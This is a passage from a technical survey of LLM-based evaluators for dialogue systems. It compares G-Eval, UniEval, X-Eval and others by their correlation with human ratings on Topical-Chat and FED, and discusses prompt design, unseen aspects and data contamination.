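G-Eval uses a separate prompt for each aspect and, with GPT-4, generates 20 answers to each prompt, so scoring a reply on four aspects takes 80 answers. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) uses only one answer per reply. Its prompt contains the conversation, the reply and a format that lists every aspect with its score range, and the model fills in all the scores together. LLM-Eval doesn't use evaluation steps or weighting.

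In one example, a chat about a cat that likes cream, the owner is warned not to give it too much and replies, "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." The reply scores 3.0 out of 5 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. The relevance score seems too low, since the reply answers the warning directly.

With Anthropic's 2023 model Claude v1.3 and a 0–5 scale, LLM-Eval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.583 with people's overall ratings on Topical-Chat, well above USR's 0.42. When Lin and Chen changed the scale to 0–100, the correlation fell to 0.499. On Persona-Chat, however, the 0–100 scale did better, at 0.515 against 0.480. Averaged over six rating sets, the two scales were almost level, at 0.468 and 0.470, so testing only on Topical-Chat would have wrongly favored the 0–5 scale.

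Researchers disagree about whether to combine aspects in this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges rate one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. Human raters show these effects, and LLM judges show related ones. But Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, tried both approaches with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that scores from one combined prompt correlated better with human ratings.

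These positions are compatible. If human ratings contain a halo effect, a judge with a similar effect will agree with them better, but its scores will be less useful to a developer trying to find what is wrong with a reply. Separate prompts are therefore safer for finding faults, even if they somewhat lower the correlation with human ratings.

Combined prompts are also easy to get wrong. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) prints one that covers all five Topical-Chat aspects. The prompt calls the reply being rated "the summary", and it gives the naturalness scale as 1 to 5 in the instructions but 1 to 3 in the answer format.

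### The evaluators compared on Topical-Chat

The next table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single replies. Most of the figures come from the comparison in *X-Eval* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The row for the version of UniEval trained on one aspect at a time comes from Zhong and colleagues. BERTScore compares a reply with a human reference by meaning instead of exact words.

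| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.146 | 0.203 | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.244 |
| BERTScore | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.273 |
| USR (2020) | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| UniEval (2022), all aspects at once | 0.512 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| UniEval (2022), one aspect at a time | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
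| G-Eval (2023), GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval (2023), GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

UniEval and G-Eval agree with human ratings much more closely than reference-based metrics do on every aspect. ROUGE-L and BERTScore agree best on engagingness and groundedness, probably because the human reference usually draws on the provided fact, so a reply that shares its words is likely to use that fact too.

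The gap between UniEval and G-Eval is much less certain, because papers give three different averages for UniEval. Liu, Shen and colleagues list the weaker version, at 0.535, which puts G-Eval with GPT-4 ahead by 0.05. Against the better version, at 0.577, the lead is 0.01. The G-Eval paper gives 0.417 for UniEval in a column headed ρ, which would make the lead 0.17, but that figure is probably a Kendall's τ. The table's columns are labelled Pearson and Spearman although its caption lists Spearman and Kendall, and 0.417 is far below what Zhong and colleagues report for either version.

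The fairest comparison uses UniEval's better version, and the ranking then depends on the aspect. UniEval leads slightly on coherence and groundedness, and G-Eval leads on naturalness and engagingness. Within G-Eval, GPT-3.5 also beats GPT-4 on engagingness and groundedness. If UniEval's scores correlate at 0.6 with G-Eval's scores from GPT-3.5, the Williams test on 360 replies gives a t of about 2.6 for G-Eval's lead on engagingness and 1.9 for UniEval's lead on coherence. Only the first would be significant, and it is one of several possible comparisons in the table.

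On this test UniEval, a small model from 2022, roughly matched GPT-4, but it had an advantage because Zhong and colleagues had trained it on synthetic examples of the same four aspects. Vasselli and Watanabe tried it on replies to everyday conversations from another corpus, DailyDialog, where people had rated content, grammar and relevance. UniEval's correlation with overall quality was 0.285, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.703. Dropping two aspects, rewriting the question about content and changing the weights raised UniEval's correlation to 0.491, with most of the gain coming from the rewritten question.

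Newer models have not clearly raised the Topical-Chat figures. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which uses open models as evaluators, reports an average of 0.596 with Mistral Large 2 and 0.514 with Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. An open model had therefore caught up with GPT-4's 2023 result. X-Eval, a small trained evaluator described in the next section, averages 0.605. Liu, Iter and colleagues had already suspected that the benchmark was relatively easy for G-Eval, because GPT-3.5 did as well on it as GPT-4. The correlation ceiling is another possible reason for the lack of clear improvement.

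### How much of the score depends on the aspect

An evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings of engagingness may not be measuring engagingness specifically. Zhong and colleagues trained versions of UniEval on one aspect each and tested them on all four. The version trained only on naturalness had a ρ of 0.547 for naturalness and 0.528 for engagingness. People apparently tend to find the same replies natural and engaging, so an evaluator can do well on both aspects by recognising generally good replies. Groundedness is more distinct. The version trained only on groundedness had a ρ of 0.511 for groundedness and 0.117 for coherence.

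Murugadoss and colleagues found something similar when they varied how much the prompt explained. The first prompt asked only for the quality of the response. The second added the name of the aspect being rated, and the third added a rubric with a definition and a description of each score. On Topical-Chat, the added detail barely changed the average Pearson correlation with human ratings, which was 0.421, 0.426 and 0.426 for the three prompts.

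Across all eight of their datasets, Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detailed rubrics improve the correlation by at most 4%. Their results by model show somewhat larger gains:

| Judge | Quality only | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
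| Llama-3-8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral (small) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The average of these six rises from 0.30 to 0.34 when the prompt names the aspect, and to 0.36 with the full rubric. The two smallest models gained most from the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo did no better with it than with the name alone, and Phi-3 got worse. Rubrics also helped more with unusual criteria, raising the correlation on one set of stories from 0.193 to 0.340. Naming the aspect is probably enough for a common criterion like coherence, but a custom criterion needs a definition.

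### Evaluation steps and explanations

The G-Eval paper tested the parts of its method on summaries, not dialogue. With GPT-4, the full method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514, compared with 0.500 without the generated steps, 0.502 without the weighting, and 0.479 for a bare request for a score from 1 to 5. Together, G-Eval's additions to the bare request raised the correlation by 0.035. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 0.346 to 0.401. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) also found that G-Eval beat plain requests for a score, though comparing texts in pairs usually did better still.

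Chiang and Lee repeated the test of the steps on Topical-Chat in 2023, using ChatGPT. They also varied what the prompt asked the model to write. These are Pearson correlations:

| Prompt | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With steps, score only | 0.393 | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.311 |
| No steps, score only | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.358 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
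| No steps, score then explanation | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

The generated steps did not significantly change the correlation for the first three aspects and lowered it for groundedness. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the instructions the model already has.

The form of the answer mattered far more. Chiang and Lee's free-answer prompt asked an ordinary question, such as how natural the reply is on a given scale, instead of demanding only a score. The average over the four aspects rose from 0.44 to 0.54. ChatGPT still mostly answered with a single number, so the gain can't come from any reasoning it wrote down.

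Chiang and Lee advise asking for explanations, and suggest that a model asked to justify its rating picks one that is easier to defend, which tends to be closer to what people would give. But the gain in their figures may have come only from dropping the score-only instruction. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can't influence it, and the average for that prompt, 0.54, is no better than for the free answer. The evidence for putting analysis before the score is stronger. That prompt averaged 0.60, with most of the extra gain on groundedness, where the model checks whether a reply uses a given fact. Working through the text first should help most with that task.

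The score-only prompt's correlations with human ratings also fell sharply when Chiang and Lee lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, or added a sentence telling the model to act as a human annotator. Correlations were more stable for the prompts that asked for an explanation or analysis.

Later studies give less reason to expect written reasoning to improve agreement with human ratings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a general benchmark of model answers. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, having the model reason before scoring made little difference to its correlation with human ratings. Averaging several sampled scores, as G-Eval does, worked better than taking the model's single most likely answer, with or without reasoning.

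Current models can also reason before they answer without being told to in the prompt. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared ratings from GPT-5.1 at two settings, Instant and High, with ratings by five PhD students. The Spearman correlation for how collaborative the speakers were rose from 0.306 with Instant to 0.437 with High, while the correlation for consistency fell from 0.284 to 0.240. The test used only 54 conversations, and the 95% interval for the 0.437 correlation is about 0.18 to 0.64, so neither difference is strong evidence that the settings differ.

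All these experiments measure correlation, which a constant bias doesn't affect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also examined the level of the scores, though on tasks other than dialogue grading. In a classification task, the judge's design seldom changed its accuracy, but detailed prompts made it 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. In a rating task, changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt between two versions of a chatbot could therefore see the average score move by most of a point even if the chatbot's quality hasn't changed. Regrading the old version's conversations with the new prompt avoids this problem.

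## Aspects the evaluator was not trained on

UniEval was trained on synthetic examples of the same four aspects it was later tested on with Topical-Chat. A developer may want to grade something else, such as a tutor's patience or a bank assistant's tact, and have no examples to train on. An aspect is unseen if the evaluator's training included no rated examples of it. To test an evaluator on unseen aspects, researchers leave some aspects out of its training, then compare its scores on them with human ratings.

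### New aspects, new conversations and new names

A test on an unseen aspect often also uses new conversations or a new task. Sometimes only the aspect's name is new.

Zhong and colleagues tested UniEval on understandability, an aspect it had no training on, by simply changing its question to ask whether a reply was understandable. On Topical-Chat, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.468, compared with 0.327 for the best version of USR.

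Liu, Shen and colleagues, who developed the evaluator X-Eval, later tested UniEval on the understandability of FED replies and found a correlation of only 0.082 with human ratings. The narrow range of those ratings probably explains part of the drop. Mehri and Eskenazi report average understandability scores of 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1 for Mitsuku, Meena and the humans, so FED has few unintelligible replies. But GPT-4, prompted with G-Eval's method, reached 0.438 on the same replies, so the narrow range can't explain the whole drop.

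UniEval failed at grading whole dialogues, which was a new task for it. On six unseen aspects of FED dialogues, its highest correlation with human ratings was 0.085. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to single replies, the only dialogue items in its training.

It is harder to spot an aspect that is new only in name. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey, found 21 differently worded qualities in human evaluations of dialogue systems. Eleven appeared in only one paper, and a comparison of the definitions showed that several meant the same thing. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023), which covers a competition, defines "engageness/likeability" as displaying a likeable personality, which is also FED's question about likeability. An evaluator trained on likeability could do well on "engageness"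 without having generalised.

X-Eval's test has a similar problem, because its training covered engagingness and one of its unseen aspects is interestingness. Liu and colleagues define engagingness as keeping up interest and continued interaction, and interestingness as stimulating engagement and a wish to continue. On Topical-Chat, the two aspects are the same ratings under different names. This overlap may also explain why UniEval, which had trained on engagingness, scored 0.435 on the interestingness of FED replies but only 0.051 on their semantic appropriateness.

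One name can also cover two qualities. FED's raters judged whether each reply was understandable and, separately, whether the system seemed to understand the user over the whole dialogue. Liu and colleagues call both "understandability" and define it only once, as the system interpreting the user correctly. If the evaluators received that definition for single replies, they scored a different quality from the one people rated.

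### What X-Eval trained on

Liu and colleagues started from Flan-T5-large, a model with about 780 million parameters that Google had fine-tuned on a wide mix of tasks. They collected rated texts covering 14 aspects for training and 13 for testing, and no dataset appears in both groups. Six of the training aspects concern summaries, and the other eight concern dialogue: relevance, coherence, consistency, diversity, engagingness, groundedness, naturalness and fluency.

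Eleven of the 13 test aspects come from FED. The other two are naturalness and informativeness in short descriptions of restaurants and hotels that programs generated from data. X-Eval was trained on naturalness in dialogue, but Liu and colleagues count an aspect separately for each task, so naturalness in these descriptions counts as unseen.

X-Eval reports 55,602 training examples, but the sets it lists add up to 160,602. The difference equals seven batches of 15,000 synthetic examples from UniEval's training data. If X-Eval was trained on everything listed, about two-thirds of its examples were UniEval's.

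For whole dialogues, X-Eval's main source of training data was DSTC9, which contains 2,200 conversations between people and ten chatbots from a competition. *FineD-Eval* (2022) lists the same eleven questions for DSTC9 and FED. X-Eval was trained on people's answers to three of them (coherence, consistency and diversity) and then tested on six others. Those six were new to it, but they came from the same questionnaire as the first three, and the dialogues in both sets were open-ended chats.

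Liu and colleagues turned each human rating into several tasks. One of their examples is a conversation with someone looking for a one-bedroom apartment. People rated the reply "I think I have just a right one for you" 0.67 out of 1 for relevance. That rating yields four kinds of task:

- **Scoring:** give the reply a 0 or a 1. The correct answer is 1.
- **Comparison:** choose the more relevant reply, this one or "Because my friend wants to meet you".
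- **Ranking:** put this reply and two others in order, from best to worst.
- **Yes or no:** decide whether the reply is relevant to the conversation.

Every prompt also describes the task and defines the aspect. The dialogue tasks were less varied than this list because they included no rankings and used comparisons only for relevance.

Of the four task formats used to train X-Eval, scoring mattered most for FED, even though X-Eval's final score comes from a yes-or-no question. Leaving out the scoring tasks lowered the average correlation on FED after the first stage of training from 0.375 to 0.281. Leaving out any one of the other three formats lowered it by less than 0.03.

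### Using one aspect to grade another

Liu and colleagues trained Flan-T5 in two stages. In the first, it learned the four kinds of task. In the second, they added sentences to each prompt describing how people had rated the same text on other aspects, which they call auxiliary aspects. They reason that a reply people find unnatural is usually not engaging either, so a rating of one aspect gives evidence about the other.

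When X-Eval grades a new text, it has no human ratings to use as clues and has to produce its own. Suppose it is grading the interestingness of the Venus remark from the first section:

1. A separate model turns the definition of each aspect into a list of numbers, and a program finds the aspect whose numbers are most similar to those for interestingness. Suppose that is engagingness.
2. X-Eval answers a yes-or-no question about engagingness, and UniEval's formula turns the answer into a score. Suppose it is 0.42.
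3. Because 0.42 is not above 0.5, the program adds the sentence "The response is generic and dull" to the prompt.
4. X-Eval answers the question about interestingness, and the same formula gives the final score.

The cut-off in step 3 discards most of the information in the first score. An engagingness score of 0.02 would have added the same sentence as 0.42, while a score of 0.51 would have added the opposite one.

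Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra sentence on Topical-Chat, where X-Eval had trained on all the aspects. The average correlation was 0.605 with the sentence and 0.600 without it. When they based the sentence on human ratings, the correlation rose to 0.664, and with random ratings it fell to 0.564. So a rating of a related aspect helps if it is accurate, but X-Eval's own ratings were barely accurate enough to help.

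They also tested whether it matters which aspects the program can choose from:

| Auxiliary aspect chosen from | Topical-Chat | FED, single replies | Average as printed | Average over nine aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aspects | 0.605 | 0.398 | 0.502 | 0.490 |
| Training aspects only | 0.602 | 0.399 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| Unseen aspects only | 0.608 | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Random choice | 0.592 | 0.381 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

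Choosing from all aspects has the highest printed average, but the averages were not all calculated the same way. The first row is the plain mean of the two datasets, while the other three weight each dataset by its number of aspects, four for Topical-Chat and five for FED. With the same weighting for every row, the lead over using only the training aspects shrinks from 0.013 to 0.001. The lead over a random choice falls from 0.027 to 0.015, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim that random selection causes "substantial performance degradation".

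### Results on FED

The next table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings on the eleven unseen FED aspects. Six aspects apply to whole dialogues: topic depth, likeability, understanding, flexibility, informativeness and inquisitiveness. The other five apply to single replies: interestingness, specificity, correctness, semantic appropriateness and understandability.

| Evaluator | Whole dialogues | Single replies |
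|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.052 | 0.128 (recomputed: 0.108) |
| UniEval | 0.030 (recomputed: 0.007) | 0.215 |
| DynaEval | 0.416 | 0.263 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | 0.574 | 0.392 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.259 | 0.335 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.573 | 0.455 |
| Flan-T5-large, no further training | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| X-Eval | 0.485 | 0.398 |

The printed averages for BARTScore and UniEval are about 0.02 higher than the means of their correlations for the individual aspects. G-Eval's two averages for whole dialogues are off by less than 0.005. BARTScore's 0.128 is the average that Fu and colleagues report over all eight FED aspects for single replies, whereas the other evaluators' averages cover only five. The origin of UniEval's 0.030 is unclear. Both figures appear in the April 2024 version, which Liu and colleagues marked as their paper for the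 NAACL conference, and in a shorter paper, *Universal Multi-Dimensional Text Evaluation Enhanced with Auxiliary Evaluation Aspects* (2024). Correcting them doesn't change the ranking, since both evaluators are last or nearly last either way.

Liu and colleagues conclude that X-Eval matches the GPT-based evaluators with far fewer parameters. On single replies it matches GPTScore but is 0.06 behind G-Eval with GPT-4. On whole dialogues it is about 0.09 behind both. Flexibility alone accounts for half of that gap to GPT-4, with X-Eval at 0.324 and GPT-4 at 0.587. These are good results for a model of X-Eval's size, but even in 2023 a developer who could afford a GPT-4 judge would have had little reason to choose X-Eval for new aspects.

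Liu and colleagues produced the G-Eval figures with their own version of the method and their own definitions of the aspects, because the G-Eval paper did not use FED. GPTScore's figures come from Fu and colleagues, whose FED prompts ask a question about the aspect and end with the answer "Yes". The question for specificity asks whether the replies are "generic or specific", so "Yes" could mean either. Of the five aspects, text-davinci-001 also had its lowest correlation on specificity, at 0.214.

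Choosing the wrong model lowered GPTScore's agreement with human ratings far more than asking a bad question did. The two models tested are the same size, but the newer one, text-davinci-003, averaged 0.168 on whole dialogues, while text-davinci-001 averaged 0.574. Fu and colleagues write that the gap between the models is larger for single replies, but their table shows a larger gap for whole dialogues. Someone who had tested only the newer model would have concluded that GPTScore can't judge aspects of a dialogue it wasn't trained on.

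### How much X-Eval gained from training

Flan-T5's correlation on the six dialogue aspects was already 0.395 before Liu and colleagues trained it. The gain from their training was largest on the aspects it covered:

| Test | Flan-T5-large | X-Eval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat, four training aspects | 0.214 | 0.605 | 0.391 |
| FED, five unseen aspects of replies | 0.247 | 0.398 | 0.151 |
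| FED, six unseen aspects of dialogues | 0.395 | 0.485 | 0.090 |

The comparison is imperfect because the conversations differ as well as the aspects, but it suggests that most of what X-Eval learned was specific to the aspects it was trained on. Still, X-Eval improved on all five unseen aspects of single replies, by 0.09 to 0.20, which is good evidence that some of the learning carried over.

For whole dialogues the results are less consistent:

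| | Topic depth | Likeability | Understanding | Flexibility | Informativeness | Inquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.377 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.424 | 0.370 | 0.417 |
| After stage one | 0.388 | 0.324 | 0.555 | 0.384 | 0.582 | 0.437 |
| X-Eval, both stages | 0.583 | 0.436 | 0.588 | 0.324 | 0.480 | 0.497 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.587 | 0.510 | 0.551 |

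The correlation for flexibility fell at each stage, from 0.424 to 0.324 overall. Training on coherence may have taught X-Eval to penalise changes of topic, even when a flexible chatbot is following the user to a new one. The drop could also be chance. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.6, the Williams test on 124 dialogues gives a t of only 1.4. Under the same assumption, t is 3.1 for the gain on topic depth, so that gain is unlikely to be noise.

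The second stage improved results a lot on topic depth but made them worse on informativeness. It added an average of 0.04 across the six aspects, a small gain for 124 dialogues.

Definitions seem to have helped more reliably. Liu and colleagues trained another version of the model on yes-or-no questions alone, without definitions. On single replies, its correlation with human ratings was higher than X-Eval's for interestingness (0.477 against 0.421) but much lower for correctness (0.203 against 0.492). A model probably doesn't need a definition of "interesting", but "correct" is more ambiguous. FED's raters used it to judge whether the reply showed an understanding of the conversation, not whether its facts were right.

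Liu and colleagues repeated the training with a larger base model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama, updating only a small set of added weights. Its correlations on FED were 0.427 for dialogues and 0.351 for replies, both lower than X-Eval's.

### Unseen aspects and general quality

DynaEval's result shows that a test on unseen aspects can be weak. DynaEval gives each dialogue a single score, which Liu and colleagues compared with people's ratings of every aspect. That score can't distinguish likeability from topic depth, yet it averaged 0.416 on the six dialogue aspects, more than Flan-T5 did when prompted with each aspect's name. General quality accounts for much of the agreement here, as it did for naturalness and engagingness on Topical-Chat.

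Some of FED's aspects also seem to overlap. *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (2023) used the FED evaluator to score replies from a chatbot called Athena. The scores for interesting, engaging and specific were correlated, as were those for semantically appropriate, understandable and fluent, so each group seemed to measure a single attribute. This may be because the evaluator used similar follow-up sentences for related aspects, but the paper notes that earlier work had found similar correlations in the human ratings of FED's dialogues.

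Fu and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's agreement with human ratings by adding related aspects to the question. When they asked only whether a reply in the FED dataset was interesting, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.308 with human ratings of interestingness. When they asked whether it was interesting, specific and engaging, the correlation rose to 0.486. Their appendix gives the first figure as 0.369, which would make the gain smaller. The correlation may have risen because the added aspects clarified what people meant by "interesting", or because they moved the model closer to judging the reply's overall quality.

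Researchers could separate these explanations with FED's existing ratings by checking whether an evaluator's likeability scores correlate better with people's likeability ratings than with their topic depth ratings. They could also test whether the evaluator's scores for each aspect predict people's ratings of that aspect better than people's overall ratings do. This baseline would be hard to beat because the same people gave both ratings, and a good impression may have raised both. An evaluator that beat it would clearly be measuring more than general quality.

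### Three rated examples in the prompt

An aspect needn't stay unseen for long, because a developer can rate a few conversations and put them in the judge's prompt. Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, tried this on FED before X-Eval existed. For each aspect they chose three FED dialogues with a wide range of ratings, and showed them to the model with their scores. These are the averages over the same aspects as in X-Eval's test:

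| Model | Whole dialogues | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 0.615 | 0.381 |
| TNLGv2, 530 billion | 0.619 | 0.350 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 0.660 | 0.421 |
| X-Eval, 0.78 billion, no examples | 0.485 | 0.398 |

On whole dialogues, all three models did better than both X-Eval and G-Eval with GPT-4. Flan-T5 is the most useful comparison because X-Eval is based on a smaller version of the same model. Size may explain part of Flan-T5's lead, but probably not most of it, since Liu and colleagues found only a modest improvement when they trained the 3-billion-parameter version. On single replies, Flan-T5 with three examples did no better than X-Eval.

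Part of the benefit came from choosing the examples by hand. With TNLGv2, a model from Microsoft, the average for whole dialogues was 0.619 with the chosen examples and 0.509 with random ones. The examples came from FED itself and demonstrated the aspect being scored, so the results would probably be lower on other conversations. This matters less for developers, who can take examples from the chatbot they need to grade.

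Huynh and colleagues also tested error recovery, meaning whether a chatbot recovers from its mistakes. It may be the most novel of FED's dialogue aspects, since Mehri and Eskenazi knew of no earlier study that had used it. Flan-T5's correlation with human ratings was lower on error recovery (0.398) than on any of the other nine dialogue aspects, while InstructGPT did much better (0.560). Huynh and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's training included no such data. Disagreement among raters is an unlikely cause, because FED's raters agreed more on error recovery than on any other aspect of whole dialogues. X-Eval was not trained on error recovery either, but Liu and colleagues left that aspect out of their results without explanation.

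### Whether a model has already read the ratings

Researchers can call an aspect unseen only if they know what was in the evaluator's training data, and for most LLM judges they don't. Mehri and Eskenazi published FED's ratings on the open web in 2020 and meant them only for testing. Nothing prevented later models from training on them, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

*FreeEval* (2024), a software framework for evaluating language models, calls this problem data contamination and includes two methods for detecting it. One measures how well a model predicts the test text on average. The other, Min-K, uses only the words the model rated least likely, since a text it was trained on should contain few words with very low probabilities. Both methods need the probabilities of individual words, which companies often don't provide. The results only suggest that a model was trained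 on a text. A model could also have been trained on a page containing FED's conversations but not on a separate page containing the ratings.

Newer evaluators have the same problem. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) covers a model that places texts on a scale with a description for each level. The model's training data are not public, so the paper can't rule out contamination and looks for indirect signs of it.

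There is no direct evidence that GPT-4 or any other judge memorised FED's ratings. Text-davinci-003 scored far below text-davinci-001, which would be surprising if the newest models had memorised the ratings by late 2022, though a model might fail to use what it had memorised. A better check would be to collect new conversations, have people answer FED's questions about them, and see whether the judge's correlations drop. The new conversations would need to vary in quality about as much as FED's, because a narrower range could lower the correlations by itself.

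X-Eval's base model is less likely to have seen the test data, because the web text used to train the original T5 dates from 2019, before FED existed. Flan-T5's later fine-tuning did include dialogue data, however. "Unseen" therefore reasonably describes X-Eval's test aspects, apart from the overlap in names and questions. For GPT-4, "unseen" means only that nobody deliberately trained the model on those aspects.

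### Other trained evaluators

Liu and colleagues mention three other small evaluators from about the same time: Prometheus, TIGERScore and a model by Shuhaib Mehri and Vered Shwartz (a different Mehri from the one who worked on FED). All three were trained on examples from a proprietary LLM. This training can cover many more aspects than existing human ratings do, because the LLM can rate any aspect someone describes. Liu and colleagues object to the cost and say the quality of the examples is hard to guarantee. The small model may also learn the larger one's biases. X-Eval's FED comparison includes none of the three, so it gives no evidence on which approach works better for new aspects of dialogue.

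*InstructEval* (2024) combines large public sets of human preferences, which record only which of two answers people liked better, with a small set of ratings by aspect. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, both for overall quality and for separate aspects.

*FRABench and UFEval* (2025) tries to separate the effect of new tasks from that of new aspects in its tests of UFEval, an evaluator for text and images. On new tasks with familiar aspects, UFEval's average accuracy was 85% on one test set and 83% on another. The paper reports that UFEval remained effective when the aspects were new too, and credits this largely to the way aspects are related, so that standards learned for one apply to another. The paper checks the unseen aspects with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. This would catch a copied definition but could miss a pair like engagingness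 and interestingness, which mean nearly the same thing in different words.

Recent tests of dialogue evaluators have mostly used new conversations rather than new aspects. *FACE* (2025) presents an evaluator for chatbots that help people find information or products, and also tests it on Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat. Only one of the six aspects rated in those datasets, maintaining context, resembled one of the evaluator's own. For that aspect, *FACE* reuses the evaluator's instructions for relevance and picks the best ones for each dataset using human ratings from the other. This tests how well an evaluator adapts to new conversations when the aspect is familiar and some human ratings are available.

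Some trained evaluators do worse on new conversations even when the aspects are familiar. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) reports on a team's entries in a competition to grade whole dialogues on ten aspects. The team's trained models correlated strongly with human ratings on the validation data but less well on new conversations rated on the same aspects, which the team attributed to overfitting. When an evaluator does badly on an unseen aspect in an unfamiliar dataset, researchers should therefore also test it on an aspect it was trained on in that dataset, to find out how much of the failure is due to the conversations.

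## Which models agree with people, and on what

Most of the results so far come from a few models tested on Topical-Chat or FED. In December 2023, Zhang and colleagues published a broader comparison of 30 LLMs on twelve rating sets, including Topical-Chat and both parts of FED. Six of the sets contain ratings of single replies, and six contain ratings of whole dialogues. The models scored replies for relevance, specificity, interestingness, understandability and overall quality, and dialogues for coherence, engagingness, diversity, informativeness and overall quality.

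### Open and closed models in 2023

Two of the 30 models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's PaLM 2 Bison, were closed. The other 28 were open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers asked the closed models to rate all five aspects from 1 to 5 in one answer, and averaged five such answers. The open models followed this format less reliably, so the researchers asked them one yes-or-no question per aspect and used UniEval's formula to turn the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score. They couldn't get those probabilities from the closed models. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in scoring methods.

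The next table gives Pearson correlations averaged over the five aspects. The "all ratings" columns include many ratings from GPT-4, so GPT-4 appears only in the other two columns.

| Model | Replies, all ratings | Replies, human ratings only | Dialogues, all ratings | Dialogues, human ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0.564 | – | 0.669 |
| ChatGPT | 0.554 | 0.479 | 0.644 | 0.627 |
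| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.541 | 0.452 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Tulu-13B | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.564 | 0.595 |
| Chimera-13B | 0.428 | 0.354 | 0.567 | 0.573 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.353 | – | 0.382 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.326 | – | 0.525 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | – | 0.161 | – |

When all ratings are included, ChatGPT's agreement with people was higher than the best open model's by 0.11 on replies and 0.08 on dialogues. Zhang and colleagues attribute the closed models' lead to their size and better training data. The study can't separate the effects of size and openness because it left out the largest open models of the time, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

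Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions with good answers, often made a bigger difference. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, had a correlation with human ratings 0.25 higher than LLaMA-7B's on replies and 0.36 higher on dialogues. The choice of examples mattered too. Tulu-13B and Vicuna-13B were both tuned from LLaMA-13B, but Tulu's correlation on replies was 0.444, while Vicuna's was 0.296, lower than the untuned model's. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and Tulu on a more varied set that included instructions written by people.

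### GPT-4 as the standard

GPT-4 supplied 38 of the study's 60 groups of ratings (twelve sets with five aspects each), including all those for dialogues outside FED. Zhang and colleagues replaced the existing human ratings for the five dialogue sets that GPT-4 rated because some came from a single rater per item and others showed poor agreement between raters.

Narayanan showed that a judge's correlation can depend almost entirely on which panel of people supplied the ratings, and the same concern applies when GPT-4 supplies them. ChatGPT comes from the same company as GPT-4, and the researchers gave ChatGPT and PaLM 2 the same prompt that GPT-4 had used to produce its ratings. Both facts could raise the measured agreement with GPT-4 without making the scores more accurate.

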